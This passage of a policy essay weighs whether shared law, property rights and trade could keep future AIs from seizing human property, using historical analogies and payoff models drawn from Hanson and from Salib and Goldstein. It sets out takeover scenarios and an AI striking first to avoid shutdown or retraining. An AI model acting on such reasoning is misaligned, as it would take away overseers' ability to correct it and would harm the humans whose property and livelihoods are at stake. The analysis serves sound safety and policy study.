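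European lawyers of the time reserved full rights under international law for "civilised" states, so governments that seized land in Africa had little reason to think that this put their own land at risk. Hannah Arendt later argued that imperial methods returned to Europe under the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. If she was right, the precedent did harm Europeans, but decades too late to deter the seizures.

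Humans wrote the law and own nearly everything, while AIs will be newcomers, but this advantage may not protect humans. The East India Company was a newcomer in Bengal, where it traded with the Mughal emperor's permission. After several military victories, it obtained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. The emperors kept their title until the British exiled the last of them in 1858.

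Some weaker parties did better. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain, which took Burma, and France, which took Indochina, both wanted a buffer between them. In 1896 they agreed to keep their armies out of its central region, though Siam lost outlying territory to each. Humans could be useful to A and B in the same way. Under the earlier treaty, the AIs had 94 units left to share after each spent 3 on defence. If leaving humans a strip worth 2 units allowed each AI to spend only 1, they would have 96. But an empty strip might work just as well.

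The best historical support for Hanson's argument comes from what is now Washington State. In the 1850s, Native American tribes there gave up most of their land in treaties that reserved their right to fish. The state restricted their fishing for generations. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable fish, and the Supreme Court largely agreed in 1979. American courts could not easily ignore these treaties, because the Constitution makes treaties part of the same law that binds everyone else.

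But the ruling came about 120 years after the treaties, when the tribes' members were citizens with votes and lawyers. In 1832 the Supreme Court had also ruled in favour of the Cherokee, and the government still drove most of them from their land six years later. In each case the same law applied to both sides, but the outcome depended on whether people with power were willing to enforce it.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

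While Hanson's argument relies on AIs fearing what other AIs would do, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) focuses on what AIs could gain from humans. It discusses AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but could not be sure of winning a war.

Under present law, an AI is its maker's property, and the maker may shut it down or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that expects this has reason to strike first, and so do humans who see the danger. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with the AIs' payoff first:

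| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect the worst.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could help protect humans, even though humans would still make the AIs work for them. It would help only if an AI got more by obeying than the 1,000 it could get by rebelling, and humans got more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both are possible in this case because the two sides have 5,000 to divide. If they had only 3,999, no division would work. The AIs would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw a right that made them poorer.

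Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner would control the courts. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Owning property would also give AIs something to lose, so legal penalties could begin to deter them.

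This calculation gives a deal in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally only raise the number of deals required, but with heavy enough discounting, no number would be enough. Suppose each deal has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last. The two sides can then expect 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than a surprise attack is worth. With these payoffs, trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that both sides must expect the trade to last.

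Shared law would protect humans only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that once humans have nothing to offer, the AIs' best strategy is again to seize what humans own. Selling land or minerals would delay this only until the AIs had bought them.

They think human work could stay valuable for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of fees, so she saves money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because steering a repair robot would use chips it needs for more important work.

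If the AI is short of energy instead, this reasoning fails, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Even where comparative advantage holds, it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour of human work saves an AI computing time that it values at 2 units of energy, while supporting the worker takes 3 units. The AI will pay at most 2. Cheaper chips would lower that maximum. Humans would then be in the position of Hanson's horses unless they could live off their property.

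In Salib and Goldstein's model, nothing would protect humans' property once trade stopped. The model treats all AIs as a single player, so no AI has to worry about what others might learn from seeing it rob humans. Salib and Goldstein defend this choice by suggesting that the first such AI might crowd out investment in others, and that its copies would share its goals. If there were many AIs instead, trade could protect humans while their work was useful, and the AIs' fear of being robbed next could protect humans afterwards.

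However, the two kinds of protection conflict. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their affairs private, because any of these could upset the balance of power. These precautions are sensible while humans are in charge, but they give humans and AIs different legal rights, a division that Hanson and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* both advise against marking.

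### A coalition with a clear line around it

If the 20 AIs formed a coalition instead of merging, they would still need rules about property, so Hanson's first step would hold. They would probably prefer general rules to a list of named owners, because new AIs would keep appearing and property would keep changing hands. But a general rule could still exclude humans. For example, the AIs could protect the property only of agents that can prove they will keep their promises, which humans might be unable to do.

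AIs that can inspect each other's programs would already have a clear way to distinguish themselves from humans, and living alongside humans would do little to blur that line. Since the line has an obvious purpose, the AIs on the safe side of it would have little reason to fear that it would move. Humans would then get almost no protection from the AIs' fear of being next, which is the part of Hanson's argument that humans' retirement depends on.

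The argument from trade holds even if the line between humans and AIs is sharp, because an AI that gains more by hiring humans than by robbing them will hire them. But the 20 AIs could agree not to bid against each other for human workers, as some firms do today, and pay them barely enough to live on.

Mixing human property with the AIs' own might also help. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and owed each other money, the AIs would have to separate the humans' 10 units from their own property before seizing them. If that used up more than 10 units, they would leave the humans' property alone. Accurate records would make the separation much easier, though, and AIs would presumably keep them.

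Humans would be safer if some of the AIs might also fail to prove their intentions. Suppose 8 of the 20 had programs that the others found hard to inspect. If the other 12 robbed humans for failing to prove their intentions, these 8 could reasonably expect to be next. The 8 own 40 units and the 12 own 60, so a fight between them could easily destroy more than the 10 units the robbery would bring in. As long as the 8 remained hard to inspect, they would have a selfish reason to insist that the law cover humans too.
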